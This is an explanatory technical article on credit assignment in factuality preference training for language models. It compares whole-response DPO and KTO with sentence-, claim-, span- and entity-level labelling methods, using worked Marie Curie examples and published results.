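# Sentence-level and claim-level credit assignment in factuality preference training

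## What a whole-response preference does to the sentences inside an answer

Factuality preference training fine-tunes a language model to make fewer false statements. The trainer samples several answers to the same prompt, uses an automatic checker to estimate how much of each answer is true, and adjusts the model to make the more accurate answers more probable and the less accurate ones less probable. It is a form of preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers instead of from examples to copy. Most widely used chatbots have had some preference training, usually with answers compared on helpfulness. This can reduce accuracy, because it tends to favour long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error.

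An answer of a paragraph or more usually contains both true and false statements. In response-level training, one label or ranking covers the whole answer, so training makes the false statements in the preferred answer more likely along with the true ones, and the true statements in the rejected answer less likely along with the false ones. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of an answer to make more or less likely based on a judgement of it. Labels on sentences or single claims would let a trainer treat true and false parts differently, but they cost more to obtain, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how much harm whole-answer labels do.

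### From sampled answers to preference pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, and their trained models are called FactTune. They trained Llama models of 7 billion parameters on two narrow tasks, writing short biographies and answering questions about medical conditions. They sampled ten answers for each biography prompt and six for each medical question. GPT-3.5 split every answer into claims (single checkable statements, also called atomic facts), and a smaller model decided whether Wikipedia supported each claim. They then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and discarded ties. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs, with no human labelling.

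The score in this recipe is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. The usual definition comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which counts a claim as supported if a stated source, such as Wikipedia, supports it, whether or not the claim is true. The system that labels the claims is called the evaluator.

Suppose a model has written two short biographies of Marie Curie, with one claim per sentence. In the first, she was born in Warsaw, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, held a professorship at Oxford, and died in 1934. Only the Oxford sentence is false, so precision is 3/4. In the second, she won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was born in Vienna, and discovered uranium. Only the Nobel sentence is true, so precision is 1/3. The first biography becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one.

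Precision has an obvious loophole. A model that wrote only "she was born in Warsaw" would score 100%. F1@K closes it by adding recall, which is full once an answer has K supported claims. With $S$ supported claims out of $C$, *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the formula, taken over from the earlier evaluator SAFE, as

$$P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

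and zero if nothing is supported. At K = 4 the chosen biography scores 0.75, the rejected one 0.29 and the one-sentence answer 0.40. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, print the recall term with all statements in the numerator, supported or not, which would give a long answer full recall however many of its claims were false. The choice of K is also a judgement call. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls it "semi-arbitrary" and reports the plain number of supported claims instead.

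On the biographies, training on whole-answer labels with FactTune raised Llama-2's precision from 70% after ordinary fine-tuning to 90%. Errors per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, while correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The gain on medical questions was smaller, from 64% to 78%. Human raters who checked the Llama-1 biographies also found a large improvement, from 58% to 85%, which suggests that the gains don't merely result from using the same evaluator to pick the training pairs and score the answers.

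Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, extended the recipe to general instructions and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. In their baseline, preference training for instruction following alone raised the number of errors per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. They asked the model itself which instructions called for facts and sampled four answers to each instruction. For the factual instructions, they added a pair made of the answers with the highest and lowest precision, provided the two followed the instruction about equally well. After a fine-tuning stage that also drew on the model's own knowledge, they trained the model on these pairs together with the ordinary helpfulness pairs. It reached a precision of 47.9% on biographies, against 42.3% for the standard procedure, with no loss in helpfulness. Training on factuality pairs alone also reduced errors but lost much of the gain in instruction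 following.

In a pilot experiment, the same group built preference pairs in which the chosen answer came from a model with access to retrieved documents and the rejected one from the model's own unaided output. The chosen biographies were more accurate (55% against 39%), yet the trained model's precision fell to 23.5%. With pairs drawn entirely from the model's own samples, precision rose to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the retrieved material contained facts the model did not know, so training encouraged it to make unfamiliar claims. This is the main reason later methods mostly train on-policy, on answers sampled from the model being trained. The result also suggests that training on a more accurate answer can make a model less accurate because of particular sentences in that answer.

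### The DPO loss

Both methods train with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. It starts from an answer's log-ratio, which measures how far training has changed the answer's probability:

$$r(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

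The loss compares the log-ratios of the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right],\qquad m=\beta\left[r(y_w)-r(y_l)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all triples in the training data. The model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model, a frozen copy from before training, assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the reference.

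The difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so it is called a log-ratio. The log-ratio is positive if training has made the text more probable and negative if it has made the text less probable. The loss falls as the margin $m$ grows, which happens when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues showed that if a model maximizes some reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference, that reward must equal $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so no separate reward model is needed. The derivation defines this reward only for complete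 answers.

Smaller units do appear as soon as one writes out the probability of an answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the prompt and the sentences before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. For an answer of $N$ sentences $s_1,\dots,s_N$, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, write

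$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},$$

where $s_{<i}$ means the sentences before the $i$-th. The same step breaks each sentence into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model actually generates.

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, that direction is

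$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s^w_i\mid x,s^w_{<i})-\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s^l_j\mid x,s^l_{<j})\right],$$

with the superscripts marking sentences of the chosen and the rejected answer. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, is the same for every token of the pair. It pushes upward throughout the chosen answer and downward throughout the rejected one. It does change from pair to pair: it is close to $\beta$ when the model still ranks the two answers the wrong way round, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this adjustment the model could degenerate. But within a pair there is nothing in the factor that depends on whether a sentence is true. (A common factor does not mean that every token's probability moves by the same amount, since the gradients it multiplies differ.)

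### Seven sentences, two pushed the wrong way

Return to the two biographies, with invented log-ratios from some way into training and $\beta=0.1$.

| Sentence | True? | Log-ratio | Factor on its gradient | Right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 1: born in Warsaw | true | 0.5 | +0.0435 | yes |
| Chosen 2: physics prize, 1903 | true | 0.3 | +0.0435 | yes |
| Chosen 3: professorship at Oxford | false | 0.4 | +0.0435 | no |
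| Chosen 4: died in 1934 | true | 0.2 | +0.0435 | yes |
| Rejected 1: chemistry prize, 1911 | true | −0.2 | −0.0435 | no |
| Rejected 2: born in Vienna | false | −0.6 | −0.0435 | yes |
| Rejected 3: discovered uranium | false | −0.4 | −0.0435 | yes |

The chosen answer's log-ratios add up to 1.4 and the rejected answer's to −1.2. The margin is 0.1 × (1.4 + 1.2) = 0.26, and the shared factor is 0.1 × σ(−0.26) = 0.0435. This is only slightly below its value of 0.05 at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical and every log-ratio is zero.

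The probabilities of two of the seven sentences are moving in the wrong direction. The false sentence about the Oxford professorship is already about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the reference model ($e^{0.4}\approx1.49$), and the next update will raise its probability again. The true sentence about the chemistry prize has lost nearly a fifth of its probability and will lose more. Both changes help to lower the loss, because together they contribute 0.06 of the 0.26 margin, or almost a quarter. Masking is one method that would remove them from the sum.

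How typical is this? For two answers with equal numbers of claims the share of wrong pushes follows directly from their precision. If the chosen answer has precision $p_w$ and the rejected one $p_l$, the misdirected claims are the false ones in the first and the true ones in the second, a fraction

$$\frac{(1-p_w)+p_l}{2}=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{p_w-p_l}{2}.$$

A pair scoring 55% and 50% therefore pushes 47.5% of its claims in the wrong direction, barely better than chance. With a gap of 20 points, the figure is still 40%. FactTune keeps every pair with unequal scores, however small the gap. Lin and colleagues compared their highest-against-lowest rule with a scheme that used every pair at least 20 points apart. The second scheme produced about 50% more pairs and nearly the same precision (45.0% against 44.9%), so the extra pairs had no visible effect on precision.

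Sampling more answers and choosing the best reduces errors in the chosen answer but does not eliminate them. Gu and colleagues drew up to 256 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one their evaluator rated most accurate. About 48% of sentences were correct in a single sample, 73% in the best of 16, and 81% in the best of 256. Some of the remaining errors may be the evaluator's mistakes, but error-free chosen answers still seem rare for a model of that size. Rejected answers probably often start well. Min and colleagues found that in all three systems they examined, statements late in a biography were markedly less accurate than early ones. Training is therefore likely to penalize the true opening of a bad answer, such as the chemistry prize above.

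Response-level training still works, as the FactTune results show. The chosen answer has the larger share of true claims, so when the two answers are similar in length, training pushes more claims in the right direction than in the wrong one. Some of the wrong pushes may also cancel out over many pairs, because a false claim in one pair's chosen answer can appear in another pair's rejected answer. The approach is also still in use. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) corrects pairs whose preference label contradicts their factuality and enlarges the required margin between right and wrong answers, but uses no token-level supervision. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of whole summaries.

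Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each text, not preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derived it in *KTO* from a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. Write $r$ for a text's log-ratio and $z_0$ for the average drift of the model from its reference. In the notation of Huang and Chen, a good text adds $\lambda_c[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))]$ to the loss and a bad one adds $\lambda_r[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))]$, where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ are the weights of the two classes. Training therefore pushes the log-ratios of good texts above the average drift and those of bad texts below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. If the labelled text is an entire answer, its log-ratio is still a sum over sentences, so the probabilities of true and false sentences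 still move together.

A trainer can treat the sentences in an answer separately by leaving out of the loss those that the whole-response preference would push in the wrong direction, or by giving some segments more weight than others. The trainer can also pair alternative sentences that follow the same opening, label each sentence as good or bad, or reward each sentence or claim separately during reinforcement learning.

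## Whether DPO already credits individual tokens

Training that pushes equally on every token of an answer can still affect tokens differently, because some of the wrong pushes cancel out over many pairs. If they cancel well enough, whole-answer labels already teach the model to treat true and false statements differently, and a trainer does not need to pay for sentence labels to get that result.

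### The log-ratio as a reward for each token

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) supplies the theory behind this view. The original derivation of DPO treats a complete answer as one choice, while this paper treats it as a series of choices in which the model picks each token given the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token $y_t$ can earn a reward $u_t$, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the answers' total rewards. This covers the case where a trainer scores only finished answers, since the whole score can be assigned to the last token.

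Let $\pi^*$ be the model that maximizes total reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference. For every token,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=u_t+V(x,y_{\le t})-V(x,y_{<t}).$$

$V$ is the value of an unfinished answer, roughly the reward still expected from that point. More exactly, it is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{U/\beta}]$, where $U$ is the reward still to come and the expectation is over the reference model's continuations. It is zero once the answer is complete. When the equation is summed over all tokens, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus $V(x)$. Since $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels as before, and the DPO loss is unchanged. The new interpretation is that a token's log-ratio measures its own reward plus the change it makes to $V$.

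Suppose the reference model has written that Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize. It is equally likely to write next that she became a professor at Oxford (false) or at the Sorbonne (true), and the choice has no effect on later sentences. If each false claim lowers the reward by 0.1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal model's odds are $e$ to 1 in favour of the Sorbonne, or 73% to 27%. The Sorbonne sentence then has a log-ratio of 0.38 and the Oxford sentence has one of −0.62, even in answers that win their comparisons. A single pair reinforces the Oxford error if the winning answer contains it, but at the optimum DPO would correct it.

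Even this ideal credit would differ from a truth label. "She had several famous students" may be true, but if the model usually goes on to name the wrong people, the sentence lowers the value of the answer and has a negative log-ratio. This negative credit is arguably better than a truth label, which would encourage the sentence.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that log-ratios can represent any token reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to shifts of reward between tokens that change neither the preferences nor the best policy. The proof assumes that both answers start from the same prompt and finish with an end marker. It covers what DPO can represent, but how close a real run comes to the right credit depends on the data, as the researchers acknowledge.

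A single pair constrains only the gap between the two answers' total log-ratios, which was 2.6 for the two biographies of Curie. If the Oxford sentence's log-ratio fell from 0.4 to −0.4 while the Warsaw sentence's rose from 0.5 to 1.3, the gap and the loss would stay the same. Training can favour the correct allocation of credit over the wrong one only if other pairs contain the same sentences in different combinations.

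The way trainers make factuality labels also breaks DPO's assumption that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that the judge picks the better answer 52.5% of the time. If trainers always mark the higher-scoring answer as chosen, the judge in effect picks it 100% of the time, which no finite gap can produce. With such labels, the loss can keep falling as the log-ratios grow, so their final values depend partly on when training stops.

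The empirical evidence in *From r to Q* is an illustrative example. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, raised the salary from 38k to 250k, changed "entry level" to "management", and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The altered tokens in both errors stood out, even though the second error came after the first, and the other tokens kept similar values. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study. The test is also easier than one on a biography, because the post was in the prompt and the model could compare the summary with it.

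Later studies of token rewards give mixed results. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots them for one pair of answers and finds them almost uniform. DPO gave lower rewards to a few wrong tokens, such as an erroneous "13", but missed subtler differences. The paper uses the plot to argue for a rival method, DPO-BMC, and one pair is as little evidence as one edited summary. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracks the size of the log-ratios through a training run. The ranking of tokens grew more like the final ranking over time, but the top fifth of tokens had only limited overlap with the final top fifth. Some drift is unavoidable, since every log-ratio starts at zero. Even so, measuring token credit halfway through training would single out different tokens than measuring it at the end.

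### Rewards inferred from whole-answer labels

Several methods build on the token-level reading by using the log-ratios as rewards. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) uses them for further training with reinforcement learning. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applies the idea to mathematics. If a reward model for final answers takes the form of a log-ratio, its partial sums score each step of a solution without the need for step labels. These rewards beat the baselines on MATH, a set of competition problems. Further training on step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset brought no improvement.

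That last result is weak evidence against collecting finer labels for factuality, because it transfers poorly from mathematics. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, explains that Math-Shepherd labels each step automatically by sampling several continuations from it and marking the step correct if enough of them reach the right final answer. The step labels therefore come from the same kind of information as the outcome labels. A sentence label from an evaluator that consults Wikipedia, however, adds information that a whole-answer ranking discards. Mathematics is also a favourable case for outcome labels because one wrong step usually ruins the solution, whereas one wrong date in a biography of twenty claims lowers precision by five percentage points.

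Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a separate reward model to score short segments of an answer. They start a new segment wherever the language model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that the inside of a phrase is easier to predict than the start of the next one. They average the segment scores to score the whole answer, and use a Bradley–Terry loss to fit these averages to ordinary whole-answer preferences. They then train the language model on the segment rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, splitting each segment's reward evenly over its tokens.

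On three general chat benchmarks, the resulting models were competitive with ones trained on whole-answer or token-level rewards. The averaging suits factuality because factual precision is itself an average over claims. But Yin and colleagues judged the method by the quality of the final model's chat answers, which doesn't show whether the individual segment rewards were right. Because segments have no labels of their own, the reward model can only learn that a segment is bad from the answers it appears in.

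Zhang calls DPO's token credit "theoretically elegant but hard to extract". The survey classes log-ratios as proxies until someone has checked them against the model's continuations from that token or the effect of replacing the token with another. The equation above suggests a way to do this, which is to sample continuations with and without the sentence and see whether the expected score changes as the log-ratio predicts.

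### How often a claim appears

A simple count shows roughly how far the wrong pushes cancel, since every pair has the same factor, $\beta/2$, at the start of training. If a claim appears in $n_w$ chosen and $n_l$ rejected answers, then to first order

$$\text{net push}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,(n_w-n_l).$$

This treats all appearances of a claim as if they had the same gradient, which is a considerable simplification.

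Suppose a false claim appears in 30% of the chosen answers and 70% of the rejected ones across 100 pairs. With $\beta=0.1$, the net push is 0.05 × (30 − 70) = −2, so the claim loses probability even though 30 chosen answers pushed it up. A false claim that appears only once, in a chosen answer, gets a push of +0.05 with nothing to offset it.

Between these extremes, reliability grows slowly with the number of appearances. Suppose each appearance of a false claim has an independent 30% chance of being in a chosen answer. If the claim appears once, it has a 30% chance of being pushed upward, which is the wrong direction. The chance of a net upward push falls to 16% with five appearances and 8% with eleven.

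For long answers even 30% is optimistic, because the more claims an answer contains, the less its ranking indicates about any one of them. Suppose two answers cover the same points, each claim has a one-half chance of being true, and the answer with more true claims wins. If one answer gets a particular point wrong and the other gets it right, then, leaving out ties, the answer with the error still wins 14% of the time when each makes four claims, 36% when each makes twenty, and 44% when each makes a hundred.

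Rare facts are averaged over the fewest answers. Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question but kept only the best and the worst, as one pair. Their training set has three questions on each of 2,682 topics, so a fact about one topic will normally appear in no more than six answers. A model that has not learned a date may also generate a different false one each time, so that each appears only once.

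Using every pair, as FactTune does, helps less than the number of pairs suggests. Among ten answers without ties, the $k$-th best wins $10-k$ comparisons and loses $k-1$, so training pushes a claim found only in that answer up a net $11-2k$ times. For a false claim found only in the second-best answer, that is seven net pushes up. If the same claim also appears in the seventh, eighth and tenth answers, the total is 7 − 3 − 5 − 9 = −10, and training pushes it down. Seeing a claim in several different answers therefore helps correct such mistakes, while extra pairs made from the same answer multiply them.

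But counting individual claims cannot explain most of what response-level DPO achieves. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it raised the share of hallucination-free sentences from 49% to 68% on topics absent from training. The pairs must have taught the model something more general, plausibly a reluctance to add specific details it is unsure of, since such details would be more common in rejected answers whatever the topic. That pattern would recur across thousands of pairs, so unrelated differences between the answers would largely average out. Whole-answer labels may therefore be adequate for teaching a model caution but still be poor at correcting a particular false belief.

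### Probability that leaves both answers

The frequency argument also assumes that a push upward makes a text more likely, but the probability of the chosen answer often falls during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. If the two Curie biographies had total log-ratios of −0.6 and −3.2 instead of 1.4 and −1.2, the loss would be the same, but both would be less likely than before training.

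The group reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a statement. The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Across all their models and word pairs, the preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 at its lowest point. The drop was sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", for example, much of the lost probability went to variant spellings of "yes".

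In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced displacement to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer.

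None of these experiments concerns factual claims, but there is reason to expect some displacement in factuality training, because two biographies of the same person sampled from the same model are often alike. If the preferred biography gives Warsaw as the birthplace and the other gives Vienna, DPO could lower the probability of both cities and raise that of a third. The loss would still decrease as long as Vienna's probability fell further than Warsaw's.

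*From r to Q* adds a mathematical reason. Averaged over the reference model's own samples, the log-ratio equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference and the trained model. This divergence measures how far apart the two models are and is never negative, so the average is below zero once training has changed the model. This matters for on-policy pairs, which start out as samples from the reference model. Chosen answers can still gain if the others lose enough, but a negative log-ratio on a sentence is not by itself evidence that the sentence is false, so interpreting token credit requires comparing sentences with each other.

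### The same claim in other words

"She was born in Warsaw" and "her birthplace was Warsaw" count as two appearances of the same claim, but DPO works on tokens, so the two wordings may not reinforce each other at all. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the reward implied by a model's log-ratios with an explicit reward model, which adds a small scoring layer to the same language model and trains on the same pairs. They used four replies that agreed with a statement as chosen answers and four that disagreed as rejected ones. Both rewards learned to rank these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit model was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time.

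Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases. According to the group's gradient analysis, this happens because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of its alternatives, which in similar contexts are often words with a similar meaning. When many answers express the same claim in different words, the updates may therefore add up to much less than the claim's frequency suggests, or even work against each other.

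That experiment used only a few short replies, which probably exaggerates the effect. With ordinary chat data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit reward still did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but the implicit reward did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already concluded in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit reward generalizes less well, and they favour an explicit reward model when trainers repeat DPO in rounds.

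A further experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that a model can recognize a good answer without being able to produce one. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen answer was a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, and the rejected answer was not. The model's log-ratios ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model could not produce a single correct route. Similarly, a model whose log-ratios separate true claims from false ones might still write false claims.

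### A comparison with explicit sentence labels

If DPO already gave each sentence the right credit, assigning it explicitly should add little. Gu and colleagues tested this with Mask-DPO, which drops from the loss every sentence that DPO would push in the wrong direction. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and with Mask-DPO, then used an automatic annotator, ANAH-v2, to check the answers to 177 questions on new topics. The untrained model scored 49.19%.

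| Method | What it does | Sentences free of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | compares whole answers | 68.44% |
| DPOP | changes the DPO loss to counter the fall in the chosen answer's probability | 67.08% |
| TDPO | reformulates DPO at the level of tokens | 70.95% |
| SePO | estimates token rewards with a separate model and trains on selected tokens | 58.45% |
| Mask-DPO | uses explicit sentence labels | 77.53% |

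Training with explicit labels gained nine points over DPO, and TDPO gained two and a half without such labels. The same annotator selected the pairs for the DPO run, so the nine points come from how the labels entered the loss. DPOP did slightly worse than plain DPO, which suggests that displacement was not the main obstacle.

SePO's low score is weak evidence about token credit in general. Gu and colleagues used the token scorer that SePO's developers supplied, and they point out that it was not trained on this task, which may explain the score. The score is also doubtful. The paper lists 254 correct and 611.4 incorrect sentences for SePO, which would make 29%, and rounding can't explain so large a difference from the reported figure.

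The comparison probably overstates the benefit of explicit labels, because ANAH-v2 was used both to label the training sentences and to score the results. On FActScore, which was not used in training, Mask-DPO scores about two points higher than DPO (25.56% against 23.43%). TDPO produced more correct sentences than Mask-DPO (704 against 548) but also many more incorrect ones (284 against 161), so a trainer who values coverage might rank TDPO higher.

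A trainer with sentence labels for a few hundred held-out answers can check how much credit DPO has assigned. After a DPO run, the trainer computes each sentence's log-ratio per token and counts how often a true sentence scores higher than a false one in the same answer. A result near 50% would mean that the log-ratios carry almost no information about which sentences are true.

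## Choosing the unit to label

A trainer who uses explicit labels must first choose whether to attach them to sentences, claims, spans (marked stretches of text, from a word to several sentences) or single tokens.

Sentences are the easiest unit to handle. Software can find them without judging their content, and every token belongs to exactly one sentence, so training can apply a sentence's verdict directly to its tokens. However, a single verdict cannot distinguish a true statement from a false one in the same sentence. Labelling each claim separately makes that distinction, but a claim is a statement extracted from the answer, and its wording may not appear there. A span is part of the answer and can be as short as the error, but the labeller has to decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends.

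Although the loss acts on tokens, a single token is rarely true or false on its own. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for detecting hallucinated claims, avoids token-by-token annotation because single tokens lack the context needed to judge meaning. Most token labels start as judgements about claims or entities, which the labelling system then copies onto the tokens they cover.

### Why a claim has no exact place in the text

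Suppose an answer about Marie Curie contains the sentence "She won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912." An evaluator would split it into two claims, "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1912". Huang and Chen have GPT-3.5 rewrite every claim to make sense on its own, because they then search Wikipedia for evidence about that claim alone.

The rewriting helps the evaluator, but neither claim appears word for word in the answer. The name comes from an earlier sentence, the words "She won Nobel Prizes in" belong to both claims, and only "1912" is specific to the second. When the evaluator finds that the second claim is false (the right year is 1911), its verdict does not indicate which tokens training should make less likely. A trainer can apply the verdicts to the whole sentence, search the answer for the words each claim came from, or have the labeller mark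 the original text from the start.

### One false claim in four

Huang and Chen judge the sentence by its claims. They compute the share of a sentence's claims that the evidence supports, and label the sentence good or bad by comparing that share with a threshold. They set the threshold at 1.0, so one unsupported claim makes the whole sentence bad. (Their printed formula requires the share to exceed the threshold, which is impossible at 1.0, but the text makes the intention clear.)

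Suppose a model writes a one-sentence biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, held a professorship at Oxford and died in 1934." Three of the four claims are true, so the share of true claims is 0.75. At a threshold of 1.0, the sentence is labeled bad, and training makes the three true claims less likely along with the false one. At 0.7, it is labeled good, and training rewards the Oxford error. Labeling spans within the sentence can give all four claims the right label, which no sentence-level threshold can do.

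| Labelling rule | The three true claims | "held a professorship at" | "Oxford" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, threshold 1.0 | down | down | down |
| Sentence, threshold 0.7 | up | up | up |
| Span covering the false claim | up | down | down |
| Span covering only the wrong word | up | no push | down |

The last two rules differ because Curie did hold a professorship, at the Sorbonne. Only the name of the university is wrong.

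The more claims a sentence contains, the more true claims are labelled bad along with the false ones. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being true, a threshold of 1.0 labels 36% of two-claim sentences bad, and 44% of the claims in those sentences are true. With four claims per sentence, 59% of sentences are labelled bad, and about two-thirds of their claims are true. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower these figures. The strict threshold could also change the model's style. Moving the Oxford claim into its own sentence would prevent the other three from being labelled bad, so training may favour short sentences whether or not they are more accurate.

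Masking reduces this problem only in chosen answers. If an annotator marks a mixed sentence in the chosen answer as a hallucination, Mask-DPO leaves it out of the loss, so its true claims are neither rewarded nor penalized. In the rejected answer, the sentence stays in the loss, and training penalizes its true claims along with the false one.

### Finding the words behind a claim

*LAQuer* (2025), a paper on tracing generated statements to their sources, uses a simple word-matching algorithm to align claims with the answer. The algorithm looks for pieces of the answer that, when joined, imply the claim. These pieces need not be adjacent, so one claim can map to several separate parts of a sentence.

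*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asks GPT-4o to return the source words along with each claim, then corrects the result with a few rules. If a name occurs twice in a sentence, a left-to-right search stops a later claim from attaching to the earlier occurrence. If GPT-4o has replaced a pronoun with a name, the rules map the name back to the pronoun. Words that several claims share, like the opening of the two-prize sentence, stay attached to all of them and receive the average of their credits. The system discards claims whose source words it cannot find. It finds a source for about 98.3% of claims, but some of those spans may be wrong.

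To test whether location matters, Xie and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, once with credit on the matched words and once with each sentence's average credit applied to all its words. The average score on four hallucination benchmarks was 25.36 with matched words and 24.40 with sentence averages. The gain is small, but averaging is a milder rule than an all-or-nothing sentence label. If supported claims count +1 and unsupported ones −1, every word of the Curie sentence gets +0.5, so even the Oxford error is rewarded. The labelled text was the model's reasoning before short answers, so the result may not carry over to biographies.

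*BALTO* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) locates the error more narrowly. Its evaluator identifies each claim as a span of the original answer and checks it against documents supplied with the question. It then picks out the smallest erroneous part of each unsupported claim. If an answer gives the wrong percentage for a fall in revenue, training penalizes only the percentage. If the evaluator can't isolate the error, training penalizes the whole claim.

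When Li and colleagues penalized entire false claims in answers to financial questions, instead of only the wrong words, the share of answers free of hallucinations fell from 92.5% to 82.4%, and a measure of how much information the answers kept fell from 57.9% to 46.8%. This may be because the words around an error, such as the company's name, also occur in true claims. Penalizing only the wrong words may help less when a model answers from memory, because those words are easier to identify when the evaluator has a document with the right figure.

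In 90 samples checked by human annotators, the evaluator was more reliable at finding the error within a claim than at deciding whether the claim was false. About 19% of the claims it flagged as hallucinated were not. In the claims it flagged correctly, 94.6% of the tokens it marked were part of the error, and it marked 89.8% of the erroneous tokens.

A further experiment by Li and colleagues bears on how strict the sentence threshold should be. They multiply the two measures above into a single score, which was 53.6 for the full method. Ignoring a random 20% of the hallucinated tokens lowered it to 48.7, while treating 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated lowered it to 33.2. This difference doesn't establish that penalizing truths is worse than missing errors, which would count against a threshold of 1.0, because the second change probably corrupted far more text. In a pilot study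 on the same benchmark, hallucinated tokens made up only 2.8% of an average answer.

*MUCH* avoids matching by splitting the answer itself into claims. Its segmenter starts a new claim at punctuation marks and at common words such as "and" or "in", so every claim is a run of characters that maps to tokens. But a fragment such as "in 1903" means nothing on its own, so the labeller still has to read the context.

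### Labelling entities directly

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, label entities such as people, places, dates and citations instead of claims. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, marks each entity in the original text and decides whether the evidence supports it. Entities with too little evidence count as hallucinated. Each token in an entity takes that entity's label. In a test on passages with planted errors, the labeling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Obeso and colleagues built these labels to train a detector that flags errors while a model is writing, but a token-level preference loss needs labels of the same form.

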